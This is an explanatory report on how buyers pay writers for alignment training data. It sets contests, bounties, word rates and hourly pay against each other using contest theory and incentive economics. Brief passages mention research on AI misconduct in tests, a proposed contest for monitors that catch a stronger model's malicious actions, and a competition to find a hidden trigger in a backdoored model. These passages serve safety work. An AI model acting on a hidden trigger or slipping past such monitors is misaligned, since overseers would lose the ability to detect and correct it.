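# Paying People to Write Alignment Training Data: Prizes, Bounties and Per-Word Contracts

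## What is bought and how writers are paid

Alignment training data is text, or a set of judgements about text, that developers use to make an AI system behave as they or its users intend. Developers' own staff write some of it, and AI models now write a great deal. Laboratories, charities and data companies buy the rest from freelance writers, specialists in fields such as law and medicine, and anonymous workers on online platforms. Some of these people enter contests and others work by the hour. The form of payment determines who bears the loss when the text turns out to be useless, and it may also affect the text's quality.

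### Where the writing goes

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large and mixed body of text. A token is the unit of text that a model reads, often a word or part of one. OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens equal about 75 English words on average. Post-training then teaches this base model to act as an assistant, using far smaller sets of examples and ratings.

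Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training, using a smaller and more selective body of text than in pretraining. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it as a bridge between the two in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any intermediate phase with less text than pretraining and more than post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use it for roughly the last tenth of base training, which was 50 billion tokens after the first 500 billion.

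Safety researchers look for several kinds of writing to use in these stages. Model answers are examples of how an assistant should respond, which the model learns to imitate in a post-training step called fine-tuning. Preference judgements are also used in post-training. An annotator, a person paid to write, label or compare text, picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training then pushes the model towards answers of that sort. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, engages crowd workers through data platforms to make such choices and to test safety, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The quantities can be large. Tice and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their models on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 preference pairs.

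Written reasoning records the thinking behind an answer or a scene. Developers fine-tune models on it so that the models write out their reasoning for people to read. In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, asked the public for transcripts of text adventure games with the game master's thoughts written out at every step.

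Stories about AI conduct show an AI system that faces a temptation or a dilemma and behaves well. Developers usually add them at midtraining, as ordinary documents, to change what the model predicts an AI will do. Whether this works is in dispute. Tice and colleagues found that adding such documents cut the rate of bad choices in a multiple-choice test from 45 to 9 per cent. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* later tested the same documents on a model similar to the company's o4-mini and reported no consistent benefit in more realistic conversations and tasks.

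Developers use hard test questions to measure a model's ability. These questions should stay out of training, because a question the model has already seen tests its memory instead. The OpenAI researchers, for example, used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to check that the extra documents had not damaged their models' general skills.

A buyer can also get almost all of this from a language model. Training text written by a model is called synthetic data, and Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million synthetic documents, totaling about 11 billion tokens.

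### One commission under different contracts

A small safety group that commissions 100,000 words of annotated dialogue (conversations between a user and an AI assistant, with notes on why the assistant answers as it does) would get about 133,000 tokens. That would be a negligible share of pretraining data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the text used for Claude Opus 5 at more than ten trillion tokens, at least 75 million times as much. The commission might have some effect in fine-tuning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on 3 million tokens of dialogue about ethical dilemmas, some 22 times the size of the commission, reduced misconduct in one set of tests to almost nothing.

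The group has $20,000 and four writers. Each writes a 25,000-word set in 125 hours, and reviewers judge 70 per cent of each set usable.

| Form of payment | What a writer gets for one set | Who bears the risk of rejection | When the writer learns the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | $20,000 for the best set, nothing for the other three | Writer | After judging |
| Bounty | $5,000 if the set meets the standard, otherwise nothing | Writer | Amount at the start, outcome after review |
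| Piece rate on all words delivered (20 cents) | $5,000 | Buyer | At the start |
| Piece rate on accepted words only (20 cents) | $3,500 | Writer, a little at a time | As each batch clears review |
| Hourly contract ($40) | $5,000 | Buyer | Rate at the start, total as the hours mount up |
| Quality bonus | $3,000, plus $2,000 if four fifths of the set passes | Both | Base at the start, bonus after review |
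| Unpaid volunteering | Nothing | Writer, who loses time | At the start |

A prize goes to the best entries in a competition after the work is done, so an entrant can write well and still earn nothing. *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest* promised at least $1,500, $1,000 and $500 for the top three stories, with payment planned for after judging.

A bounty pays a fixed sum to anyone who delivers work that meets a stated standard. Whether a writer is paid depends on how the buyer interprets that standard, not on the quality of other writers' work. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten transcripts it accepted, and left acceptance entirely to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher there, or his delegates. It was also willing to advance the costs of promising attempts and deduct them from any later payment. Such an advance shifts part of the loss from a failed attempt back to the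 buyer.

Piece rates pay per unit, such as a word, a step or a question, and a writer's pay depends heavily on whether the contract counts units submitted or units accepted. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, let buyers decide whether to accept work. When it closed in September 2026, it gave buyers 30 days to approve the last submissions and award bonuses. Writers lose less from a refusal when units are small. MIRI estimated that one full transcript, of about 1,000 steps, would take a skilled author two months, and a writer who has a single step refused loses a tiny fraction of that work. MIRI paid new projects $10 a step from March 2023.

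Under an hourly contract, the buyer bears the risk of rejected or slow work. A writer who spends 200 hours on the set costs the group $8,000. US federal procurement rules make a similar distinction. Under FAR's *16.202-1 Description* (2026), a firm fixed price places maximum risk on the contractor. A contractor whose costs run over must generally finish at a loss or default, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contract Types* (2010). A bonus on top of a base payment resembles what the same report calls an incentive contract, in which the two sides share the risk.

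Pay by the hour is common in AI data work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks advertised jobs, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. However, hourly workers risk losing their hours when a project stops, which the table doesn't show. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese-language feature, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. Mercor, a company that sells training data, hired her to write sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what makes an answer ideal. The project paused two days after she began, and some days later a supervisor announced that it was over, although nobody had rejected her work.

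Volunteers know from the start that they will earn nothing, but contest entrants can also end up unpaid. *Hyperstition for Animals*, a 2026 essay competition, offered $100 to each of ten winners and published every entry, including those that won nothing, on the open web for future models to learn from.

### What the buyer cannot see

Buyers can't reliably judge a writer's effort from the finished text. MIRI wanted thoughts that helped compose the story, rather than explanations of what had happened in it. But a writer could finish the scene first and make up the thoughts afterwards, and the page might look the same. Buyers who pay by the hour sometimes monitor the worker instead. Mercor's offer required Katya to install monitoring software on her computer, 科技迷M reports. Such software can record activity but is little help in distinguishing careful thought from idle typing. Payment by the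 word removes the need to count hours, but it tempts writers to pad their text instead. Padding is a form of gaming, which means raising one's pay by meeting the letter of the payment rule without doing the work the buyer wants.

Reviewers can in principle judge the quality of the writing, but reviewing it costs money. Reading the 100,000 words once at 250 words a minute takes nearly seven hours, and a reviewer who checks whether the notes match the dialogue will need much longer. If the group pays for every word and keeps 70 per cent, its acceptance rate, each useful word costs about 29 cents instead of 20, before paying reviewers. Code is easier to check because a computer can run it to test whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, as 科技迷M points out, and AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who can write down what good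 work in their field looks like.

Even a careful reviewer may check for the wrong thing. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant passed up a chance to do something unethical. The rate of misconduct in their tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. With transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, it fell to about 3 per cent. A reviewer who checked only whether the assistant had behaved well would have accepted both sets. Models wrote these transcripts, but the same problem applies to text commissioned from people. The final test of quality for this sort of text is a training run, and writers expect to be paid before then.

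The third problem is false authorship, where a person takes the money and has a model do the writing. The buyer then pays human rates for synthetic data it could have generated itself, and loses whatever it hoped to gain from a human author. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 study that found up to 46 per cent of the marketplace's workers using AI for their tasks. Contests have the same problem. Werdmuller (2026), in *Like sunrise over a sink*, comments on press reports that entrants to a prestigious short-story prize were accused of submitting AI-written work, though the accusations do not prove who wrote the stories.

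### Many good items or one best

Someone who runs a contest for a better battery needs only one design that works, and the failed designs cost little beyond the judging, so it makes sense to pay only for the best. A dataset, by contrast, is worth roughly the sum of its usable items, less whatever they repeat. In the commission above, the winning set supplies only a quarter of the words the group wants, so four decent sets would be more useful than one excellent set and three failures.

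Variety matters because a model can generalise from a narrow set of examples in more than one way. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) midtrained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, then trained both copies on identical statements of those preferences. One copy came to favour affordable things in general and the other came to favour American positions in politics and culture, so the cheese examples alone did not determine what the model learned. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of software tools to training conversations, along with more varied instructions, improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations, even though the tools were of no use in the conversations.

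Researchers who build such datasets aim for volume and variety. Tice and colleagues generated an average of more than 2,800 documents showing good conduct for each test scenario, in forms from research papers to film plots. MIRI thought it would need about 100 transcripts, or 30 million words in total, and set aside $1 million of its $1.2 million budget for anyone who could show how to produce them at scale.

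One excellent text can be very valuable, chiefly when a model will write many more texts from it. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, split up Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave, and had Claude write dialogues from the pieces. A prize might be a sensible way to buy a text like that. A prize alone seems less likely to supply variety. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and Sentient Futures' *Selected Stories*, a dataset drawn from a 2026 writing competition, contains only the six winning entries.

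### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody has compared all these contracts on a real alignment dataset, so the case for any one of them has to draw on several kinds of evidence. Economic theory predicts how a writer who weighs money against effort would respond to each payment rule. It can reveal a bad rule before anyone spends money on it, but it does not measure how much damage the rule would do, and its assumptions may not fit people who write because they care about AI safety.

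Experiments measure behaviour directly. When researchers randomly assign workers to different rates of pay, a clear difference in the work is good evidence that pay caused it. But the tasks tend to be short and the sums small, and a finding about labels that pay a few cents each may not carry over to two months of annotated fiction. Field studies cover real contests with large prizes, but entrants usually choose which contests to enter, so a bigger prize may appear to improve the work when it only attracted better people.

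Project records such as the one MIRI kept on its announcement page are the most directly relevant sources. They give actual terms and dates, including the May 2024 closure of MIRI's project. But each is the buyer's own account of a single project, with no comparison to another project under a different contract.

Labour reporting covers things buyers tend to leave out, such as waiting for work and unpaid training. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes both. Such reporting is good evidence that these things happen, but weak evidence of how often. A union with a stake in the findings helped produce that study, and most of the workers in the feature by 科技迷M appear under pseudonyms for fear of retaliation, which makes their accounts hard to check. Job-board figures cover far more roles, but they record the pay offered rather than what workers received.

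## What contest theory predicts about prizes

Economists treat a prize contest as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder receives the item. In a writing contest, the bid is the entry and the item is the prize money. In *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*, Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011) use this model to calculate the quality of each contestant's entry and how much of the combined work is wasted when the buyer can use only the winning entry.

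Terwiesch and Xu (2008) observe in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* that a marketing department would rather have 101 good salespeople than one outstanding one and 100 bad ones. A dataset buyer is mostly in the same position.

### A worked example

Suppose *n* writers compete for one prize worth 1. Each writer knows their own ability, *v*, and knows about the others only that each ability is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An entry's quality equals the writer's ability times their effort, with effort measured in the same unit as the prize. The writers are risk-neutral, so they value a one-in-ten chance of $20,000 the same as $2,000 in hand.

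If better writers submit better entries, a writer of ability *v* wins when all *n* − 1 rivals have lower ability, which has probability *v*ⁿ⁻¹. The writer could also submit the entry expected from someone of ability *z*, and would then win with probability *z*ⁿ⁻¹. Write *q*(*z*) for the quality of that entry. It costs the writer *q*(*z*)/*v* in effort, so the expected gain is *z*ⁿ⁻¹ − *q*(*z*)/*v*. In equilibrium nobody gains by changing their entry, so this expression must be largest at *z* = *v*. That gives *q*′(*v*) = (*n* − 1)*v*ⁿ⁻¹, and because a writer with no ability produces nothing,

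*q*(*v*) = ((*n* − 1)/*n*) *v*ⁿ.

With ten writers, a writer of ability 0.9 puts in effort worth 0.35, submits an entry of quality 0.31 and wins 39 per cent of the time. A writer of ability 0.5 has about a one in 500 chance of winning and puts in very little effort.

Averaged over all possible abilities, the combined quality of the entries is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) and the quality of the best one is (*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

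| Writers | All entries together | Best entry | Average entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

With ten writers, a buyer who can use every entry gets nearly twice as much quality as one who uses only the winner. Chawla and colleagues prove that in a contest of this kind the best entry has, on average, at least half of the total quality, whatever the spread of abilities, so the ratio never exceeds two. The same money would buy a single entry with the full 0.82 in quality if writers first bid for the contract and only the winner did the work. Conventional procurement auctions work this way, but the buyer must be able to hold the winner to the promised quality.

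The figure of 0.82 overstates the contest's value to the buyer, because it counts many poor entries as equal to one good text. The nine losing entries have an average quality of only 0.04. If reviewers throw out everything below 0.2, the buyer keeps about 1.4 entries on average, with a combined quality of 0.66, which is closer to one and a half times the winner's quality than to twice. Together, the writers spend effort worth 90 per cent of the prize, or $18,000 on a prize of $20,000.

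Contests often set a minimum standard to discourage low-quality entries. With ten writers, the standard that most improves the best entry is a quality of 1/11, but it raises that entry's quality only from 0.450 to 0.455. It also keeps out everyone with an ability below 0.79, which lowers the combined quality of all entries to 0.78. With two writers the gain is larger, from 0.25 to 0.33, because a single rival puts little pressure on either writer.

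### One prize or several

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how an organiser should divide £100 between a first and a second prize, and proposed a ratio of three to one. He didn't state the organiser's goal. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, assumed that the organiser wants to maximise the sum of all entries, which suits a dataset buyer fairly well. Their contestants are risk-neutral and have private, independent abilities, as in the worked example.

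Whether to split the prize money depends on how the difficulty of writing changes with each page. If the tenth page is as hard to write as the first (a linear cost), or easier (a concave cost), the whole sum should go to a single first prize. If each page is harder than the one before (a convex cost), two or more prizes may produce more work in total. Moving money from the first prize to the second makes the ablest writers ease off, because they have less to gain from beating the runner-up. Average and weaker writers try harder, because second place is within their reach. With linear or concave costs, the work lost from the ablest writers always outweighs the work gained from the others. With convex costs, the ablest writers are already working at a point where extra pages are hard to write, so a bigger first prize draws less additional work from them, and splitting the money can produce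 more overall.

In one of Moldovanu and Sela's examples, three contestants face costs that rise with the square of the quality they deliver, and the best split of the prize money is about 63 per cent for the winner and 37 per cent for the runner-up. They also mention the economist Avinash Dixit, who offered $20 to the student who clapped longest. Moldovanu and Sela tried clapping themselves and report that the pain increases faster and faster, so they recommend several prizes.

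Long writing jobs probably have convex costs too, since a writer who has finished fifty dialogues is tired and short of ideas. Convex costs alone don't justify a second prize, because the condition for one also depends on the number of contestants and the spread of their abilities. *Optimal contests*, a 2024 paper in *Theoretical Economics*, notes that economists came to regard the general problem as intractable.

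Olszewski and Siegel (2020), in *Performance-maximizing large contests*, worked out which prizes maximise total performance in contests with very many entrants. When contestants dislike risk and have convex costs, the best design is a long list of prizes that shrink gradually with rank. Raising one prize makes people just below that rank compete harder, but lets everyone above it relax a little, so the organiser should limit the size of each prize. The result fits a buyer who values every entry. Olszewski and Siegel warn that their method is not suitable for finding the single best product.

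Contestants' attitudes to risk can matter as much as costs. Archak and Sundararajan (2009), in *Optimal Design of Crowdsourcing Contests*, find that with risk-neutral contestants the organiser should put the whole budget into the top prize, even when it wants several entries. If contestants are sufficiently averse to risk, the organiser may do better to offer more prizes than the number of entries it wants. However, Drugov and Ryvkin (2021) show that risk aversion need not favour sharing the money when the value of an extra dollar to contestants depends on how hard they have worked.

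These results assume a fixed set of contestants. In practice a writer can choose among contests, and *The Allocation of Prizes in Crowdsourcing Contests* models that choice. Stronger contestants prefer contests with a single prize and weaker ones prefer several, so how an organiser divides the money also affects who enters. The organiser may therefore do best with several prizes even if it cares only about the top entry.

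### Few entrants or many

Early theory recommended small contests. In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) modelled equally able firms competing to produce the most valuable innovation for a sponsor. He found that each firm works less as more firms compete, so the sponsor should limit entry. Later work in the same line recommended only two contestants.

Terwiesch and Xu objected that a large field also brings more varied attempts, which benefits a buyer who needs only one success. One of the project types they modelled is the ideation project, such as designing a logo, in which contestants are equally able and the winner is whoever happens to suit the buyer's taste. Story writing is close to this. Each contestant's effort is proportional to (*n* − 1)/*n*², so it falls by 64 per cent as the field grows from two to ten. The best of ten entries can still be better than the best of two,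 because the buyer has more chances to find something it likes. Open entry is therefore the right policy in ideation projects if the buyer cares only about the best entry, but not if it cares only about the average one.

A dataset buyer cares about the total, which in the worked example keeps rising with the number of writers even as the average falls sharply. But going from ten writers to 100 adds only 0.16 to the total. If each entry ran to 25,000 words, reading the 90 extra entries once at 250 words a minute would take 150 hours.

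Körpeoğlu and Cho, in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, found a mistake in Terwiesch and Xu's analysis of projects where contestants differ in expertise. A bigger field lowers everyone's chance of winning, but the strongest rival is also likely to be better, so the most able contestants may work harder to stay ahead. In the worked example, as the field grows from two to ten, a writer of ability 0.95 raises the quality of their entry from 0.45 to 0.54, while one of ability 0.5 cuts theirs from 0.125 to less than 0.001. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, observed this split in 755 software contests. Open entry is therefore a good policy more often than Terwiesch and Xu concluded, and it can sometimes be right even for a buyer who values the average quality of entries.

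### Where a dataset breaks the assumptions

Most writers are risk-averse. A writer with three equally good rivals has a one-in-four chance of winning $20,000, which on average equals the $5,000 that a contract would pay. Someone with rent due after 125 hours of work will usually prefer the contract, so the contest may lose good writers for reasons unrelated to their ability. One remedy is a contest in two rounds. Many people submit something short, so those eliminated lose days of work instead of months, and a few finalists then write the long version with a much better chance of being paid. Terwiesch and Xu suggest two rounds for a different reason, to restore effort when there are many entrants.

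Judges make errors and have tastes, and contestants who expect this put in less work. In Terwiesch and Xu's ideation model, effort is inversely proportional to the spread of the buyer's unpredictable taste. When the judge is very unpredictable, the winner is chosen almost at random. This is a serious problem for stories about AI conduct, because two careful readers may disagree about which story would teach a model more.

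Some entrants don't decide how much effort to put in. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) points out that people who enter arts and literature contests may already have a finished piece and decide only whether to submit it. A larger prize may then attract more existing stories without making any of them better. That is good value for a buyer who wants existing fiction, but it doesn't help one who needs a new format, such as dialogue with notes on every answer.

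Near-duplicate entries are a separate problem. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, a large field helps because entrants make independent attempts, and even then the benefit diminishes. Going from 10 entries to 20 improves the expected luck of the best one only as much as going from one to two. Entrants who study the same past winners, or get help from the same language model, are not independent. Ten versions of one plot might each deserve a high score, but the dataset gains little after the first.

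The models also measure quality on a single scale, so a judge who ranks entries on it can't reward a writer for covering something the others left out, even though the buyer may need that. An organiser could run a separate contest for each theme, with its own prize, but in theory writers would then put in less effort. Splitting the ten writers of the worked example into two contests of five, with half the money each, lowers the combined quality from 0.82 to 0.67, and splitting them into five contests of two lowers it to 0.33. A theme that attracts only one writer gets no effort, according to *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026), since that writer wins regardless. Whether the variety is worth the lost effort depends on how much a second story on the same theme adds to training, which contest theory doesn't cover.

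### A prize or a fixed standard

Britain's Longitude Act of 1714 promised bounties of £10,000, £15,000 or £20,000 for methods of finding longitude at sea, depending on their accuracy.

Suppose the buyer in the worked example instead offers a bounty of 0.55 to each of the ten writers who delivers an entry of quality 0.45, the expected quality of the best entry in the contest. A writer of ability *v* needs effort of 0.45/*v* to reach that standard, so the offer is worth taking only for writers with ability above 0.82. On average, 1.8 writers take it. The buyer's expected spending is 1 and the expected combined quality is 0.82, both the same as in the contest, but now every entry is good enough to use and everyone who writes one is paid.

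In exchange, the buyer can't be sure how much it will pay. In about one case in seven nobody delivers, and in about one in eleven the buyer owes four or more bounties, at least 2.2 times the budget. Capping the number of bounties limits the overspend, but it turns the offer back into a contest, with writers competing on speed. The buyer must also know roughly how able the writers are to set a sensible standard, which it doesn't need to know to run a simple prize contest.

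The bounty in this calculation depends on a standard that both sides can check. Taylor starts from the opposite case, where the sponsor can't observe the work and no court could verify the quality of the result. In that case, a buyer who has promised a bounty saves money each time it rejects a submission, so writers have to trust it to judge fairly. A contest organiser owes the same sum whoever wins, so it can't save money by judging harshly. This is an argument for prizes wherever quality is a matter of judgement, and it applies to MIRI's bounty, because MIRI's own staff decided what was acceptable.

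If both sides can verify the work, theory gives less reason to prefer one form over the other. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that pay by rank and pay by individual output can produce the same efficient effort from risk-neutral workers. They also found that some risk-averse workers would prefer pay by rank. This seems plausible when a task turns out to be much harder than anyone expected, because every writer might miss a fixed standard but somebody would still win the prize.

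### Which safety problems are precise enough

A prize for reaching a technical goal requires stating the goal, which is often the hard part in AI safety. In *AI safety prizes*, the blogger OscarD (2026) argues that prizes work best when the winner is hard to predict and a valid solution is easy to verify, and sorts the field by these two criteria.

OscarD puts compute verification first, meaning ways to check how other parties use their AI chips. An organiser could pay for a working prototype of a device that restricts a data centre to running existing models, with a limit on the device's cost. AI control, which tries to keep even a misaligned model from doing harm, falls in the middle. A contest could ask for a supervisor built on a weak model that catches a stronger model's malicious actions at some minimum rate, within a fixed computing budget. Some problems in interpretability, the study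 of models' internal workings, are also easy to check. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 competition to find the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. OscarD is pessimistic about specifying a solution to alignment itself, or even to a narrow part of it, and thinks policy work is a poor fit because its quality is so subjective.

Alignment training data varies along this scale. A buyer can specify a hard test question quite tightly, as one that has a single defensible answer and that current models get wrong. Length, format and subject are easy to specify for any text. But only a training run can show whether a story or a piece of written reasoning works, so the organiser has to write rules about something else. OscarD warns that people will game a large prize with bad winning conditions. He considers expert panels as an alternative, but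 they take more work, and entrants may learn to write what the judges like. He also notes that prizes discourage people from sharing early results, and suggests smaller awards for partial progress and promising failures, on condition that the winners publish them.

In a reply to his post, a commenter named Austin says he thinks enthusiasts for prizes overrate the pot of money and underrate the work of finding entrants, giving them quick feedback and making it easy to take part. He credits the book review contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten with finding good writers, but found the results of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's much better-paid essay prizes disappointing. The all-pay model also leaves out this work. It takes the contestants as given, and doubling the prize doubles the quality of every entry.

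## What theory predicts about word rates, hourly pay and quality bonuses

Writers paid by the word, by the hour or through a base payment with a bonus don't have to outdo rivals to earn something, but they can often earn more without writing any better.

### What a word rate buys

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard theory of this problem. A worker divides limited attention among several tasks, or aspects of one task, and the employer can measure only some of them. Higher pay for a measured task draws attention away from the others. Its leading example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would make teachers drill basic skills and neglect creative thinking. A factory that pays by the piece may likewise get more output of lower quality.

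In the commission described earlier, the writers earn 20 cents a word and produce 200 words an hour, which comes to $40 an hour. If one of them can reach 300 words an hour by padding the dialogue and skimping on the notes, her pay rises to $60. A flat $40 an hour removes that temptation, but she also gains nothing by finishing sooner.

If the buyer can count words perfectly but can't measure care at all, the best word rate under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is the value of an extra word minus the value of the care the writer gives up to produce it. If an extra word is worth 25 cents and displaces care worth 15 cents, the rate should be 10 cents. If it displaces care worth 30 cents, the buyer shouldn't pay for length at all. The two kinds of work can also make each other easier, as when writing good notes makes the next line of dialogue come faster. The formula then gives a higher word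 rate.

A fixed wage with no bonus can therefore be the best contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who can tell whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure the builder's attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all their effort into speed. The proof assumes that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless, and that builders will do a certain amount of work without a bonus because they don't mind it. The second assumption seems plausible for a writer who cares about AI safety, but less so for an anonymous platform worker.

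They also suggest splitting the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A buyer could pay one writer by the word for dialogue and another by the hour for notes. This would not have suited MIRI, which wanted the thoughts to help compose the story.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that a magazine might pay freelancers by the word and staff reporters a fixed wage. In their theory, independent workers can be given stronger incentives because they own something whose value they want to protect. For a freelance writer this could be a reputation, but an anonymous annotator has no byline to protect, so paying them by the word is riskier.

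### How often the buyer must check

A buyer who pays by the piece can discourage careless work by inspecting some of it. Suppose a writer saves effort worth *s* by being careless, the buyer detects careless work with probability *d*, and a writer who is caught loses *L*. Carelessness gains *s* for certain and costs *dL* on average, so careful work pays when

*d* > *s*/*L*.

Suppose a piece pays $10 and a writer can save $5 worth of effort by writing it carelessly. If a writer who is caught loses only the fee, the buyer must catch at least half of careless pieces to deter carelessness. If the writer would also lose future work worth $200, the total loss is $210 and the buyer needs to catch only about 2.4 per cent.

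The $200 is how much more the future work is worth to the writer than anything else they could do with the time. It is close to zero for someone who can find an equally good job or open a new account under another name. It also shrinks as a project nears its end. When it falls to $20, the buyer must catch 17 per cent of careless pieces, and on the last piece the figure is back to 50 per cent. A writer who expects the project to stop without warning, as Katya's did, has reason to discount future work from the first day.

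Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only 60 per cent of the careless pieces they read, they must read 4 per cent of all pieces to catch 2.4 per cent of the careless ones. If they also wrongly reject 10 per cent of careful pieces, being careful protects a writer less, so the reviewers must read 4.8 per cent of all pieces. A careful writer then has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being unfairly dismissed on each piece, or 38 per cent over 100 pieces. A buyer with fallible reviewers should therefore look for a pattern of failures before dismissing anyone.

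### Check items

Check items are tasks whose right answer the buyer knows, and the buyer mixes them in with the real ones. The buyer can then compare a worker's answer with the right one instead of relying on a reviewer's judgement, and can reuse each item until workers start sharing the answers.

One check item with two possible answers is weak evidence of a worker's accuracy, because a worker who guesses will be right half the time. With 20 items and a pass mark of 15, a worker who is right 90 per cent of the time passes in 99 cases out of 100, while one who guesses passes in two.

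Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, argue that check items and random inspections waste a lot of effort when used enough to motivate workers. The audit condition suggests that this holds mainly when workers have little to lose beyond the fee for one small task. Check items have a narrower use than inspections because they work for labels and ratings but not for stories, which have no known right answer. A buyer of stories can still use check items to test its reviewers, for example by including a text with a known flaw among those they review.

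Once the buyer has a score from check items or inspections, it has to decide how pay should depend on that score. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a threshold bonus, which an annotator either earns or doesn't, with linear pay, which rises steadily with the score. For each, it measures the buyer's shortfall from an ideal world in which the buyer sees quality directly. If *n* is the number of items checked, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* under linear pay and 1/√(*n* log *n*) under a threshold bonus. Going from 100 checked items to 1,000 therefore cuts the shortfall tenfold under linear pay and less than fourfold under a threshold bonus.

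A threshold bonus mainly motivates people who are close to the threshold. In the commission above, each writer earns a $2,000 bonus if 80 per cent of the set passes. A writer who is confident that 95 per cent will pass gains nothing by improving, and one on course for 50 per cent may give up. Paying for each accepted word avoids both problems. The comparison assumes that annotators can choose any level of quality, whereas earlier work found that threshold bonuses work better when people choose among a few fixed levels of effort. The rates also apply as the number of checked items grows large, so they don't show which form is better for a project with only 20.

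### Paying people to agree

Many judgements in alignment training data have no known correct answer. Two careful annotators may disagree about which of two replies is kinder, and the buyer can check their answers only against each other.

Paying for simple agreement doesn't work, as an example in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows. A product is equally likely to be good or poor. Buyers are satisfied 85 per cent of the time if it is good and 45 per cent of the time if it is poor. A dissatisfied buyer should conclude that the product is probably poor, but the next buyer still has a 54 per cent chance of being satisfied. A dissatisfied buyer who is paid for matching the next report should therefore claim to be satisfied.

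Their solution, called peer prediction, uses each person's report to forecast another person's and pays more for a better forecast. A report of "dissatisfied" produces a forecast that the next person will be satisfied with probability 0.54, while a report of "satisfied" produces a forecast of 0.71. The payment is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the next person's actual report. A dissatisfied buyer can expect −0.69 for telling the truth and −0.75 for lying. The organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive.

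Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, since nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest, but it is not the only one. If everybody reports "satisfied" without trying the product, each person scores the logarithm of 0.71, or −0.34. Honest reporting averages only −0.63, so the annotators would all be better off if none of them did any work. The organiser must also know the 85 and 45 per cent figures in advance, which a buyer starting a new kind of dataset won't know.

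Under Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. People then earn a reward if their answer is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators call a story harmful when the typical prediction was 20 per cent. Those who said "harmful" score the logarithm of 0.30/0.20, about 0.41, and those who said "harmless" score −0.13. Annotators also earn a separate payment for accurate predictions. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so that people who hold a view predict more support for it than people who don't. In the experiments in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, the scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise brands and terms that didn't exist.

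Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that the truth serum's guarantee requires many people to answer each question. A dataset buyer can seldom afford more than a few. A later version works with small groups, but it pays the maximum when everyone gives the same answer.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own method pays two annotators for agreeing on a shared item, then subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each says "good" on the many other items they label. In the table below, half the items are good, and a careful annotator judges 80 per cent of all items correctly. Two careful annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

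| What the two annotators do | Chance that they agree | Agreement expected by chance | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work carefully and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One works carefully, the other tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always say "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both work carefully, but one reports the opposite | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Both call the longer half of the items "good" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

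Always saying "good" now earns nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that in their model no equilibrium pays annotators more than careful, honest work. If there is any chance that a trusted person labels each item honestly, careful work becomes essentially the only equilibrium. A buyer could arrange this by placing its own staff among the annotators.

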